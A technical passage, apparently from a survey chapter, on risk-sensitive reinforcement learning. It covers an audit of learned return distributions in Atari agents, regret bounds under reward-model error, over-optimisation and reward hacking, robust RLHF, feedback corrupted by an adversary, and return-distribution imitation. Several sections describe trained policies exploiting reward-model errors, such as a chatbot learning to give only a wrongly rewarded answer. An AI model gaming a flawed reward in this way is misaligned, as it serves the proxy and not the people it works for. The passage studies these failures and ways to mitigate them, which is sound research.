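Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, made that comparison for 33 agents playing simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. The agents each used QR-DQN, C51 or IQN, algorithms that learn a return distribution for each action. The games supplied the rewards, so the comparison did not involve errors in a learned reward.

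The audit looked for states where the learned distributions imply a trade-off between risk and return. For the two actions with the highest estimated means, Prasad took the W1 distance between their learned return distributions and subtracted the difference in means. The remainder is zero if one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, so a cautious user and one who maximises the mean can disagree only where it is positive. The steady and gambling policies from the first section have equal means and a W1 distance of 4.5, so their remainder is 4.5.

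For each agent, Prasad ranked 2,000 states by this number and tested 49 from all parts of the ranking. Each test restarted the game from saved copies of the state, 2,000 times for each of the two actions, and let the agent play on. Prasad counted a trade-off as refuted if the learned number was larger than the real outcomes could plausibly produce, at 95% confidence, and as confirmed if the number computed from the real outcomes exceeded sampling noise, after correcting for testing many states.

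Two earlier versions of the audit gave wrong answers. In one, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future and none of the risk appeared real. The other used a small fixed threshold and accepted two-thirds of the trade-offs as real, when those were all noise.

The table below gives the results for QR-DQN. The last two columns cover the states near the top of the ranking where the action with the better CVaR at α = 0.1 was clear from the real outcomes.

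| Game | Refuted among the top 2% of states | Safer action picked by learned CVaR | Safer action picked by estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 84% | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 84% | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 66% | 52% | 48% |

Across the three algorithms, the refuted share among the top states ranged from 40% to 95%, and the audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states it tested. Large numbers are easier to refute than small ones, so a high rate near the top doesn't prove that the agents ranked the states badly. But the QR-DQN agents' rankings were no better than chance. When Prasad randomly shuffled the learned numbers among each agent's tested states, the refuted share was 81%, compared with 79% for the real ranking.

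The test was sensitive enough to detect real trade-offs. In a ten-step corridor where the agent chose between a safe reward and a gamble with the same mean, it confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and the other four had no real trade-off. The correlation between the learned and real numbers was 0.92 in the corridor and almost zero in the games. QR-DQN can learn risk when the risk is large and obvious. The games seem to contain few real trade-offs as large as the ones the agents predicted, so the audit is mainly evidence of false alarms and weaker evidence about missed dangers. For example, in some Breakout states the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures gave the same return, yet the learned distributions still showed a trade-off.

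False alarms can still lead to bad decisions. In Breakout, choosing by learned CVaR gave a true CVaR that averaged 0.20 below the best choice, while choosing by the mean fell short by 1.36. In Seaquest, the mean did better, with a shortfall of 0.30 against 0.65 for learned CVaR. These figures come from only 27 and 35 states, respectively, but IQN also helped in Breakout and did worse than the mean in Asterix. Prasad found nothing that would let a user predict which case applied.

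When QR-DQN was trained to maximise CVaR, 88–98% of the top trade-offs were still refuted. Averaging five networks lowered the refutation rate in Asterix from 95% to 57%, but produced confirmations only in Breakout, where there were eight. Rescaling the learned numbers reduced refutations only by making the numbers too small to indicate any real trade-off.

For a fixed policy, one can avoid the network's estimate by running the policy, scoring the recorded episodes with the learned reward and computing CVaR from those scores. The remaining errors are the reward error, which is at most Hε, and sampling error. Sampling error can be substantial because only 100 of 2,000 episodes fall in the worst 5%.

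## Optimising a policy for the learned reward

Designers usually learn a reward to train a policy on it, and training makes the policy depend on the reward's errors. The bound for a fixed policy still applies to the trained policy, because the same ε covers every policy. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest expected return under the learned reward. Its return distributions under the learned and true rewards differ by at most Hε in W∞, which is 0.5 in the running example with H = 200 and ε = 0.0025.

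Choosing the policy with the highest estimated return favours policies whose estimates have large positive errors. Suppose 1,000 policies have the same true expected return, and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 0.65 on average, although the mean error over all 1,000 policies is close to zero. A uniform bound on the errors already accounts for this selection effect because it limits the largest error.

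### Regret of at most 2Hε

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy under the true reward and Ĵ(π) for its expected return under the learned one. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward. The regret of π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), and

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + Hε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + Hε ≤ J(π̂) + 2Hε

The first step applies the fixed-policy bound to π*, and the last applies it to π̂. The middle step holds because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. The regret is therefore at most 2Hε, which is 1 in the running example. If training stops at a policy whose learned return is η below the best, the regret is at most 2Hε + η. With discounting and an infinite horizon, 2Hε becomes 2ε/(1 − γ).

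The proof uses only one fact about the mean: a reward error changes it by at most Hε for any policy. The same bound holds for quantiles, exponential utility, CVaR and any other objective that never falls when returns rise and that rises by c when every return rises by c. An agent that maximises one of these objectives under the learned reward therefore also has a regret of at most 2Hε, measured by that objective.

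The best policy for CVaR often has to track the total reward collected so far. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, always compute this total from the estimated reward, so the fixed-policy bound still applies.

Adding a constant to every return doesn't change the probability of missing a target by that constant, so the guarantee for this probability is weaker. In the running example, suppose π̂ minimises the probability that the learned return is 41 or less. Its probability of a true return of 40.5 or less is then no higher than any other policy's probability of a true return of 41.5 or less.

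A constant offset causes no regret when every episode has the same length, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Subtracting the best constant at each step therefore improves the regret bound from 2Hε to the gap between the largest and smallest signed errors, summed over steps.

A clear lead under the learned reward also reduces the possible loss. If π̂ leads another policy by g in learned return, its true return can be at most 2Hε − g lower than that policy's, so in the running example any learned lead above 1 means that π̂ also has the higher true return. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) prove a formula for the worst-case regret in a one-step problem, where a language model chooses among possible answers to a prompt, in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If each answer's reward may be wrong by up to δ, always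 giving the top-scoring answer has a worst-case regret of 2δ minus its lead over the runner-up, or zero if the lead is larger than 2δ.

### An example that nearly reaches the bound

Suppose the first action puts the agent on branch A or branch B, and each branch gives a constant reward over all 200 steps. The learned reward is 0.0025 too low on branch A and 0.0025 too high on branch B.

| Branch | True reward per step | Learned reward per step | True return | Learned return |
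|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5025 | 0.5000 | 100.50 | 100.00 |
| B | 0.4976 | 0.5001 | 99.52 | 100.02 |

The agent chooses branch B and loses 0.98, just under the limit of 1. Bringing the two learned returns closer together brings the loss as close to 1 as we like. Both branches are deterministic, so every quantile and every CVaR equals the return. The factor of 2 is therefore necessary for those objectives as well.

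### When a tiny error changes the choice

A policy with low regret can still have a very different return distribution from the best policy. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe and a risky opening move. Neither move earns a reward itself, and each is followed by 200 rewarded steps with no further choices. The safe move leads to a reward of 0.501 at the first of these steps and 0.5 at the others. The risky move leads to a reward of either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, with equal probability. The learned reward is wrong only at the first rewarded step after the safe move, where it gives 0.499 instead of 0.501.

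| Measured with the true reward | Best policy for the true reward | Best policy for the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Possible returns | 100.001 | 0 or 200 |
| Expected return | 100.001 | 100 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 100.001 | 0 |

An error of 0.002 in one reward turns a certain return into an even gamble. This shifts the true return distribution by 100 in W1, or H/2, although the regret is only 0.001. A smaller error doesn't reduce the shift if the two moves are also closer to a tie. With 0.500001 and 0.499999 in place of 0.501 and 0.499, the distribution still shifts by 100.

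The fixed-policy bound holds for both policies. The error changes the safe policy's return by 0.002 and leaves the risky policy's returns unchanged. The highest achievable expected return changes only from 100.001 under the true reward to 100 under the learned one. In general, this maximum changes by at most Hε, and *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives the discounted version, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H. The error still switches the optimal policy from the safe one to the risky one, because their expected returns are almost equal.

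Under the learned reward, the risky policy returns 0 or 200 with equal probability, which exactly matches its true return distribution. Anyone who checks the learned return distribution before deployment will therefore see the risk, but they won't see from that distribution alone that a safe policy with almost the same mean was available.

Someone who worries about low returns could maximise CVaR instead, and the agent would then choose the safe move under either reward. But CVaR can also rank very different policies equally. A policy that always returns 40 has the same CVaR at 0.05 as one that returns 40 in the worst 5% of episodes and 160 in the rest, although their means differ by 114. Any criterion that reduces a distribution to one number will sometimes have this problem. Bellemare and colleagues note that all optimal policies have the same expected return but can have many different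 return distributions.

Xu shows that the policy can jump at any exact tie between finitely many actions. To prove this, Xu raises the long-run value of one tied action by a small amount η, leaves the other tied actions unchanged, and constructs a reward function for which these altered values are optimal. This function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)η, but the raised action is now the only optimal one. If the agent had been choosing evenly among m tied actions, its action probabilities move by (m − 1)/m in total variation, however small η is. The policy is stable when a single action is best in every state and stays best for all nearby rewards. Xu argues that ties are common in language models because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer.

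### Making the choice less sensitive

One way to avoid jumps is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for spreading probability over several actions, scaled by a temperature τ. The best policy then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the long-run value of the action, including later bonuses. Xu proves that a reward error of ε changes the action probabilities in any state by at most ε/(2τ(1 − γ)) in total variation. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.05 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.01 it is 5, which guarantees nothing because total variation never exceeds 1.

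In the example above, with τ = 1, the agent takes the risky move with probability 49.975% under the true reward and 50.025% under the learned one, so the true return distribution moves by 0.05 instead of 100. The policy is stable because it chooses between the two moves almost at random. The loss in expected return is small, at most τ times the logarithm of the number of actions at each decision, but a cautious user would prefer that the agent never took the risky move.

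Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) show in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that the best policy for a regularised objective is also a best policy under a worst-case reward chosen by an adversary, which is another reason to regularise.

The designer can also use risk to settle near-ties. The candidates are all the policies whose learned mean is within 2Hε of the highest, and the designer picks the one with the best learned CVaR. The policy with the highest true mean is among the candidates, and no candidate has a regret above 4Hε. In the example, the safe and risky policies are both candidates under either reward, so the agent follows the safe policy both times. The choice can still change abruptly when a small error moves a policy into or out of the set of candidates.

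### Why a small average error is not enough

These guarantees need a bound on the largest error, but tests of a reward model usually measure its average error on data like its training data. Suppose developers test a reward model on answers from an early version of a chatbot. One bad answer makes up 1 in 10,000 of these answers. The reward model gives it a reward of 1, but its true reward is 0. The model scores every other answer correctly, and the best of them has a reward of 0.9. The average error is only 0.0001, but a chatbot trained to maximise the learned reward gives only the bad answer, so its regret is 0.9.

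If the bad answer were ten times rarer, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would still be 0.9. No positive average error is small enough on its own to rule out a regret this large. A small enough average error does rule it out if every state-action pair makes up at least a share q of the data, because no single error can then exceed the average error divided by q. But with 1,000 equally common pairs, the average error must be at most 0.0000025 to guarantee that no error exceeds ε = 0.0025.

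Optimisation also shifts the policy's occupancy measure towards overestimated rewards. In the earlier example with large errors in a few unfamiliar states, training could raise the share of steps spent in those states from 0.1% to 100% if the errors are positive and the agent can stay there. The weighted bound would then rise from 0.12 to 20.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers reward models that can't represent the true reward exactly. Such a model fits best near its training data, but the policy moves away from that data as it is optimised. Even with unlimited reward data of the same kind and unlimited policy training, the process may therefore not reach the best policy.

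For example, suppose an answer's true reward is 4x(1 − x), where x is its length as a share of the maximum, so the best length is half the maximum. The data cover lengths from 0 to 0.4 evenly, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. The best fit is about 0.11 + 2.4x, with a typical error of 0.05 on the data. This line is highest at the maximum length, where the true reward is 0. Collecting more data spread evenly over the same range would give the same line.

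A learned reward can also work for one agent and fail for another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out that researchers mostly judge a learned reward by the agent trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues instead used learned rewards to train new policies from scratch, and found failures in both small tabular problems and continuous control. A likely reason is that the first agent's behaviour determined where the reward received feedback, while a new agent explores different states.

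The usual sign of over-optimisation is that the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true reward rises and then falls. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues found this pattern in language models, using a stronger reward model in place of the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds the same pattern in a wide range of environments and reward functions, and derives an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward.

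A uniform bound ε on the reward error limits how far the true return can fall, because any gain in learned return above 2Hε, where H is the horizon, is also a gain in true return. If only the average error is bounded, the true return can fall however much the learned return rises.

### Penalising policies that leave the data

An average error does give a guarantee if the designer penalises policies that depart from the data. In the chatbot example, let the coverage ratio C(π) be the largest ratio between how often a policy gives an answer and how often that answer appears in the data. If the average error is ε̄, the expected reward of π is wrong by at most C(π)ε̄. Let π̃ be the policy that maximises Ĵ(π) − C(π)ε̄, its worst-case expected reward. Then

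J(π̃) ≥ Ĵ(π̃) − C(π̃)ε̄ ≥ Ĵ(π*) − C(π*)ε̄ ≥ J(π*) − 2C(π*)ε̄

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most 2C(π*)ε̄ for policies that stay within a set distance of the initial model. The data therefore have to cover the best policy, but not every policy the optimiser might try.

In the example, always giving the bad answer has a coverage ratio of 10,000, so its penalty is 1 and its penalised reward is 0. If the best answer makes up 1% of the data, always giving that answer has a ratio of 100, a penalty of 0.01 and a penalised reward of 0.89. However, the designer has to know ε̄, and the guarantee is useless if the data barely cover the best policy.

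*Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures the departure by the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and a reference policy. This divergence is the squared relative difference between the two occupancy measures, averaged over the reference policy's occupancy measure. The paper proves that penalising this divergence during training can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward. In its experiments, penalising differences in occupancy worked better than the standard method of penalising differences in action probabilities. One advantage of using occupancy is that it captures how small differences in actions can add up over an episode and lead to very different states.

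Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst reward that has a given correlation c with the learned reward. They measure the correlation only on states and actions that the reference policy visits, so the true reward can be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. This is much weaker than a uniform bound. For a policy that stays within the visited pairs, they prove that the true reward per step improves on the reference by at least

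c·m − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − m²)

where m is the new policy's average learned reward. Both rewards are on a scale where the reference policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With c = 0.9 and m = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 when χ² = 2. At χ² = 10 it is −0.41, so the same learned gain no longer rules out a loss.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, a simulated pandemic, glucose monitoring, a gridworld and language-model training. Its worst-case scores were better than those of the older χ² penalty, as expected of a method that trains for that score, and it stayed competitive on the true reward. Keeping policies within the data was hard, and some reached pairs that the reference never visited. The researchers left trajectories with such pairs out of the worst-case score and reported the frequency of these visits separately. Much of the problem came from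 a neural network that estimates how the two occupancy measures differ. Training this network more thoroughly greatly reduced the visits, even with the older penalty.

### Minimising the worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues do assume a uniform bound. For each prompt, their main method allows the absolute errors in reward to sum to at most δ over all possible answers, so no single answer's reward can be wrong by more than δ. They express this as a bound on the Wasserstein distance between distributions over reward functions, but show that only the mean reward of each answer matters.

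They argue that training for the highest worst-case reward can be too cautious, because a reward that gives every answer a low score provides no reason to prefer one to another. They minimise the worst-case regret instead. Suppose two answers have learned rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and δ = 0.3.

| Policy | Probability of the first answer | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the top answer | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
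| Maximise the worst-case reward | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Minimise the worst-case regret | 2/3 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Maximising the worst-case reward splits the probability evenly between the answers, regardless of which scored higher. Minimising the worst-case regret also splits the probability but gives more to the first answer. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the answers correctly, the regret method earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case reward method. Always giving the top-ranked answer would do best in that case, so the theorem concerns the true reward lost by hedging unnecessarily.

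Computing the exact solution requires the learned reward of every possible answer, and a language model has too many possible answers to score them all. The practical algorithm instead samples a group of answers to each prompt and adds a bonus to their learned rewards. The bonus is larger for answers that score well but have low probability. The algorithm also increases δ as the model moves away from its starting point, because reward errors tend to grow there. Because of these approximations, the exact regret guarantee doesn't carry over to the trained model.

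Wang and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters and evaluated it with a larger reward model that they didn't use for policy updates. The learned reward agreed with the larger model on 85.7% of pairs of answers. The table gives each method's highest gain as measured by the larger model, averaged over five runs, and its gain in learned reward at the same point. PPO and GRPO are standard training methods without a robust correction.

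| Method | Gain according to the judge | Learned gain |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Maximise the worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Minimise the worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |

The regret method did best, but its gain in learned reward was still much larger than the gain the judge measured. The comparison takes each method at its peak, and developers without a judge wouldn't know when to stop training. The researchers also used the stronger model to set δ and tune other settings, so the method needs some access to a better reward.

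These figures also give a rough idea of how large a uniform error can be in practice. For GRPO, the two gains differ by 1.53. A uniform error of ε can make them differ by at most 2ε, so if the judge's reward were the true reward, ε would be at least 0.77. The regret bound of 2ε would then be at least 1.53, which is more than GRPO's gain. The comparison is rough because the two reward models may use different scales, but the bound would have been of little use here.

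### Learning from corrupted or noisy feedback

Errors can also enter through the feedback. Ni and Lai study an agent that maximises CVaR and learns its reward from one comparison per episode between its latest trajectory and a fixed reference. An adversary can flip up to N of the answers. They assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that the agent knows N, rather than assuming a uniform error bound.

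A flipped answer does the most damage when the agent has little other information about that kind of trajectory. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to comparisons where its reward estimate is uncertain, and sets the weight before receiving the answer. This caps the effect of each flip. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest CVaR under any reward that is still plausible.

When the agent knows the transition probabilities, regret over K episodes grows roughly as √(K/α) + N/α, with factors that depend on the number of features and on how informative the comparisons are. The first term comes from ordinary randomness in the answers and the second from flipped answers. Compared with maximising the mean, α = 0.05 multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the second by 20. The factor 1/α appears because an adversary can concentrate the errors on the worst trajectories, whereas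 a uniform bound limits the error on every trajectory.

In a small two-step test with 6,000 episodes, 20 flips and α = 0.2, the weighted method had a total regret of 2,603 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 without the weights. When the agent also had to learn the transitions, the regret was about 3,600 with the weights and 6,000 without them. A third method, which did not account for flips, sometimes had lower regret than the robust methods. But its range of plausible rewards became unreliable, and with 80 flips the true reward fell outside that range in every trial.

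Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, consider noise in numerical rewards. They divide the range of rewards into intervals and let the noise move a reward from one interval to any other. A single error can therefore be as large as the whole range, so there is no useful uniform bound on the error in the observed rewards. Their method trains a classifier to predict which interval the observed reward falls in, given the state, the action and the next state. It then uses the most likely interval to correct the observed reward.

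When observed rewards contain errors, choosing the action with the highest most likely reward can work better than choosing the one with the highest average. Suppose one action has a true reward of 1, which the agent observes as 0 in 40% of cases, while another always gives 0.7. The average observed reward for the first action is 0.6, so an agent that relies on averages picks the second. The most common observation for the first action is still 1, so an agent that relies on the most likely value correctly picks the first.

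Chen and colleagues tested the method in 48 settings, combining four simulated robots, three interval counts and four noise levels. Its return was the highest or within 5% of the highest in 44 settings, compared with 11 for the best existing method. A version that must estimate the intervals itself also reached 44. With other kinds of noise, where the intervals don't apply, this version won or tied in 10 of 12 settings, compared with 7 for the earlier method. But on one robot with uniform noise, it scored 2,332, while standard training with no correction scored 2,779.

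The correction works only if the true value is observed more often than any wrong one. If the agent in the example observed the reward of 1 as 0 in 60% of cases, the most likely value would be 0, and more observations would only make the classifier more confident in that wrong reward.

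## Imitating an expert's return distribution

Instead of optimising a reward, a designer can train an agent to copy an expert. The Hε bound for a fixed policy is useful here too, although the reward error is now deliberate. Lazzati and Metelli want the agent to copy the expert's attitude to risk as well as the expert's average return, so they compare whole return distributions. From N recorded trajectories of an expert policy πᴱ, the task is to find a policy π̂ with

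W1(η(π̂), η(πᴱ)) ≤ ε

where both return distributions use the expert's reward. They call this return distribution matching. In this section, ε is the W1 error allowed to the imitator, not a reward error. The letter δ stands for the accepted probability of missing that target, and S and A for the numbers of states and actions.

Most imitation methods train a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure. For any policy, even one that depends on the past, some Markovian policy has the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected return under every reward. A Markovian imitator can therefore match the expert's expected return. Lazzati and Metelli cite two earlier methods, by Santara and colleagues (2018) and Lacotte and colleagues (2019), that also match the CVaR at one chosen level. Both still produce Markovian policies, although the best policy for CVaR generally depends on the past.

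### An expert who remembers

A Markovian imitator can fail to match an expert's return distribution, as a three-step example shows. The first step gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a lucky state, which gives a reward of 1, or an unlucky state, which gives 0. Both lead to the same final state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The expert takes the rewarded action only after the unlucky state, so the expert's return is always 1.

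A Markovian policy's choice in the final state cannot depend on the previous state, so it takes the rewarded action with the same probability q in either case. Its return is 2 with probability q/2, 0 with probability (1 − q)/2, and 1 otherwise. The expert's return is always 1, so returns of 0 and 2 each differ from it by 1, and W1 is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 for every q. With q = 1/2, the policy matches the expert's occupancy measure and mean return, but its average return over the worst quarter of episodes is 0, compared with 1 for the expert.

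The gap can grow in proportion to the length of the episode. Suppose the first 100 rewards are all 1 or all 0, with equal probability, and the agent then chooses the next 100. An expert who always compensates has a return of exactly 100. By the same calculation, every Markovian policy has a return distribution at a W1 distance of 50 from the expert's.

The imitator needs little memory in these examples. In the three-step problem, the total reward so far is 1 after the lucky state and 0 after the unlucky one, so a policy that takes this total as an input can copy the expert exactly.

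### Why total variation would need too much data

Lazzati and Metelli also prove that whether the task is feasible depends on the choice of distance. In their example, the environment draws each new state at random from S − 1 possibilities, whatever the agent does. The expert takes the same action at every step except the last, where its action may depend in any way on all the earlier states. There are (S − 1)ᴴ⁻¹ equally likely histories. With one fewer demonstration than that, each history has at least a 1/e (about 37%) chance of being missing from the data. For a missing history, the data contain no information about the expert's last action.

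In this example, such mistakes change the return because the reward for each combination of state, action and step is a different power of ten. The digits of the return therefore identify the whole trajectory, so two trajectories that differ only in the last action have different returns. For any algorithm, there is an expert for whom the expected total variation distance between the expert's and the imitator's return distributions is at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18, even if the algorithm knows the environment and the reward. With three states and 20 steps, this holds even with 524,287 demonstrations.

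With two actions, the rewards at the last of those 20 steps are at most 10⁻¹²⁰. An imitator that copies the constant action and then guesses at the end has a W1 error below 10⁻¹²⁰. Total variation counts each wrong guess in full, even though it has almost no effect on the return.

### Tracking a rounded total

Suppose first that the designer knows the reward. Consider a policy that looks at the state, the step and the total reward so far, and takes each action as often as the expert does on average in that situation. Lazzati and Metelli prove that its return distribution is exactly the expert's. The proof goes forward one step at a time:

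1. At the first step, both policies are in the same state with a total of 0.
2. Suppose that at some step, each pair of state and total is equally likely under both policies. Because the new policy uses the expert's average action probabilities for each pair, each combination of state, total and action is then equally likely too.
3. The state and action determine the next reward and the probabilities of the next state, so the pairs at the next step also match.
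4. After the last step, the totals are the returns, so the return distributions match.

The policy can differ from the expert on individual histories. If two histories lead to the same state and total but the expert reacts differently to them, the policy averages the two reactions. The same proof works for any other summary of the past whose next value depends only on its previous value and the latest state and action.

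Under the power-of-ten reward, every history has its own total, so a policy that tracks the total must store exponentially many entries, one for each history. Rounding every reward to the nearest multiple of θ avoids this and changes each reward by at most θ/2 if 1/θ is a whole number. Let πθ be the policy that tracks the rounded total and uses the expert's average action probabilities. Comparing πθ with the expert takes three steps.

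| Change | Largest change in the return distribution |
|---|---|
| Score the expert with the rounded reward instead of the true one | Hθ/2 |
| Replace the expert with πθ, still using the rounded reward | 0 |
| Score πθ with the true reward again | Hθ/2 |

The total is Hθ, so with H = 10 and θ = 0.025, πθ is within 0.25 of the expert. It needs at most 361 different totals at any step. The policy takes the rounded total as input whichever reward is used to evaluate it, so it behaves the same way in every row.

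The same three steps give a bound of Hθ in W∞, because the first and last steps rescore a fixed policy and the middle one is exact. Every quantile and CVaR of πθ's return is therefore within Hθ of the expert's. But a program with only N demonstrations can't compute πθ exactly, and the additional error is bounded only in W1.

### RS-BC: copying the actions

RS-BC, short for risk-sensitive behaviour cloning, needs the demonstrations and the reward, but no model of the environment. It works in three steps.

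1. Round the rewards, and compute the running total at every step of every demonstration.
2. For each combination of step, state and running total, count how often the expert took each action.
3. Use these frequencies as the policy's action probabilities. Choose uniformly at random in any combination that never occurs in the data.

In the three-step example, two demonstrations are enough if one passes through the lucky state and the other through the unlucky one. The expert takes each action once in the final state, so ordinary behaviour cloning, which ignores the total, would learn to choose between them at random.

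The general guarantee splits the target error ε equally between rounding and errors in the estimated action probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli allow 2Hθ for rounding and choose θ = ε/(4H). Let κ be the average error in the estimated action probabilities, summed over the steps. A wrong action can change the return by up to H, so they bound the resulting W1 error by Hκ. To keep this bound within ε/2, κ must be at most ε/(2H).

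The required number of demonstrations grows with 1/κ², which contributes H²/ε². It also grows with the number of states and the number of possible pairs of step and total, which is at most 4H³/ε. Adding up the errors over the steps contributes one more factor of H. Apart from further logarithms, the result is

N of order S·H⁶·(A + ln(1/δ))·ln(1/δ)/ε³

With the constants from the proof, this bound is about 3 trillion demonstrations for two states, two actions, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The best bound for ordinary imitation that Lazzati and Metelli cite, from Foster and colleagues, grows as SAH³/ε². Lazzati and Metelli suspect that the extra factor of 1/ε is unavoidable and that H⁶ may be larger than necessary, but they prove no lower bound in W1. In their simulations, RS-BC does well on small problems with a few hundred demonstrations, so the worst-case figure is a poor guide to typical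 problems.

### RS-KT: copying the histogram

RS-KT, short for risk-sensitive imitation with known transitions, is a two-step method that also uses the environment's transition probabilities, so it needs far fewer demonstrations.

1. Compute the rounded return of each demonstration and make a histogram of these returns.
2. Among all policies that track the rounded total, find the one whose rounded return distribution is closest to the histogram in W1.

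The second step is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. Its main unknowns are the probabilities of being in state s with running reward g and taking action a at step h. The transition probabilities impose linear constraints on these unknowns, because the probability flowing into each pair of state and running reward must equal the probability flowing out. The return distribution is also linear in the unknowns. W1 is the area between two cumulative distribution functions, and adding a few more unknowns makes it possible to write this area as a linear expression. The policy then comes from dividing each action's probability by the sum over all actions at the same state, running reward and step.

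The program is polynomial in size but can still be large. With 50 states, five actions, H = 10 and θ = 1/70, it has about 1.75 million main unknowns.

To find how many demonstrations are needed, let c be the largest gap between the histogram's cumulative distribution function and that of the expert's rounded returns. Returns lie between 0 and H, so the area between the two functions is at most Hc. The imitator's error then has four parts.

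| Change | Largest W1 cost |
|---|---|
| From the expert's true returns to the expert's rounded returns | Hθ/2 |
| From the expert's rounded returns to the histogram | Hc |
| From the histogram to the imitator's rounded returns | Hc |
| From the imitator's rounded returns to the imitator's true returns | Hθ/2 |

The third row holds because πθ is a feasible solution to the linear program. Its return distribution is exactly the expert's rounded return distribution, which is within Hc of the histogram, and the optimal policy's return distribution is at least as close. If the software solves the program only approximately, the gap between its solution and the optimum adds to the error.

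The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about cumulative distribution functions, guarantees a gap of at most c with probability 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2c²)

The bound on the number of demonstrations does not depend on the number of states S or actions A, because the demonstrations are only needed to estimate the distribution of a single number, the return. Ordinary imitation needs at least on the order of S demonstrations, even when the transitions are known, because its guarantee must hold for every reward.

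Lazzati and Metelli use the triangle inequality more often than the table does and arrive at a total of 7Hθ/2 + 2Hc. They choose θ = ε/(7H) and c = ε/(4H), so that each part is half of the target. Substituting this c into the inequality gives

N ≥ 8H² ln(2/δ)/ε²

Their 2025 preprint has 2H² where it should have 8H². This is an arithmetic error, since the proof for several candidate rewards in the same appendix uses the same c and gets 8H². The error doesn't change the order of growth, H² ln(1/δ)/ε². For H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the corrected formula requires about 2,950 demonstrations, and the printed one about 740.

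The shorter route in the table recovers most of the difference. Its total error is Hθ + 2Hc, so with the same θ, rounding takes up a seventh of the target and leaves the rest for sampling. About 1,000 demonstrations are then enough. If the rewards are already multiples of θ, rounding adds no error, c can be ε/(2H), and the printed constant of 2H² is correct.

These numbers are for an average error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is a weak guarantee for an agent meant to copy an attitude to risk. A W1 error of 1 allows the CVaR at α = 0.05 to be wrong by up to 20, which is more than the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing about the worst 5% of episodes. Guaranteeing that this CVaR is within 1 of the expert's requires ε = 0.05. By the corrected formula, that takes 400 times as many demonstrations, or about 1.2 million.

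The two algorithms also differ in that RS-BC copies the expert's actions, while RS-KT matches only the expert's return distribution. Suppose two routes always have a return of 5 and the expert always takes the left one. RS-BC learns to go left, but RS-KT may go right because both routes give the same return distribution. This doesn't matter if the reward includes everything the expert cares about. But if the expert avoids the right-hand route for a reason that the reward leaves out, RS-BC still learns to avoid it, while RS-KT may not.

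RS-BC can learn from demonstrations that record the reward at each step, but RS-KT needs the reward for every state and action, including those the expert never tried. This is because RS-KT's linear program searches over policies that may try them.

### Tests on random problems

Lazzati and Metelli compared both algorithms with ordinary behaviour cloning (BC) and MIMIC-MD, a standard imitation method that uses known transitions. For each problem size, they generated 50 random environments with random experts and drew three sets of demonstrations from each. In most tests, the experts' choices depended on the history. The table gives the average W1 distance from the expert's return distribution after 10,000 demonstrations.

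| States, actions, steps | Expert | θ | RS-BC | RS-KT | BC | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 | History-dependent | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 50, 5, 5 | History-dependent | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 2, 2, 20 | History-dependent | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| 2, 2, 5 | History-dependent | 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 2, 2, 5 | Markovian | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

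In the first row, BC's error falls from 0.099 with 20 demonstrations to 0.072 with 300, but further data reduce it only to 0.068. RS-BC's error is already 0.022 with 300 demonstrations and continues to fall. BC's remaining error comes from its Markovian policies and is more than twice as large in the 20-step problems. It also varies widely between problems, with a standard deviation of 0.058 around the average of 0.068.

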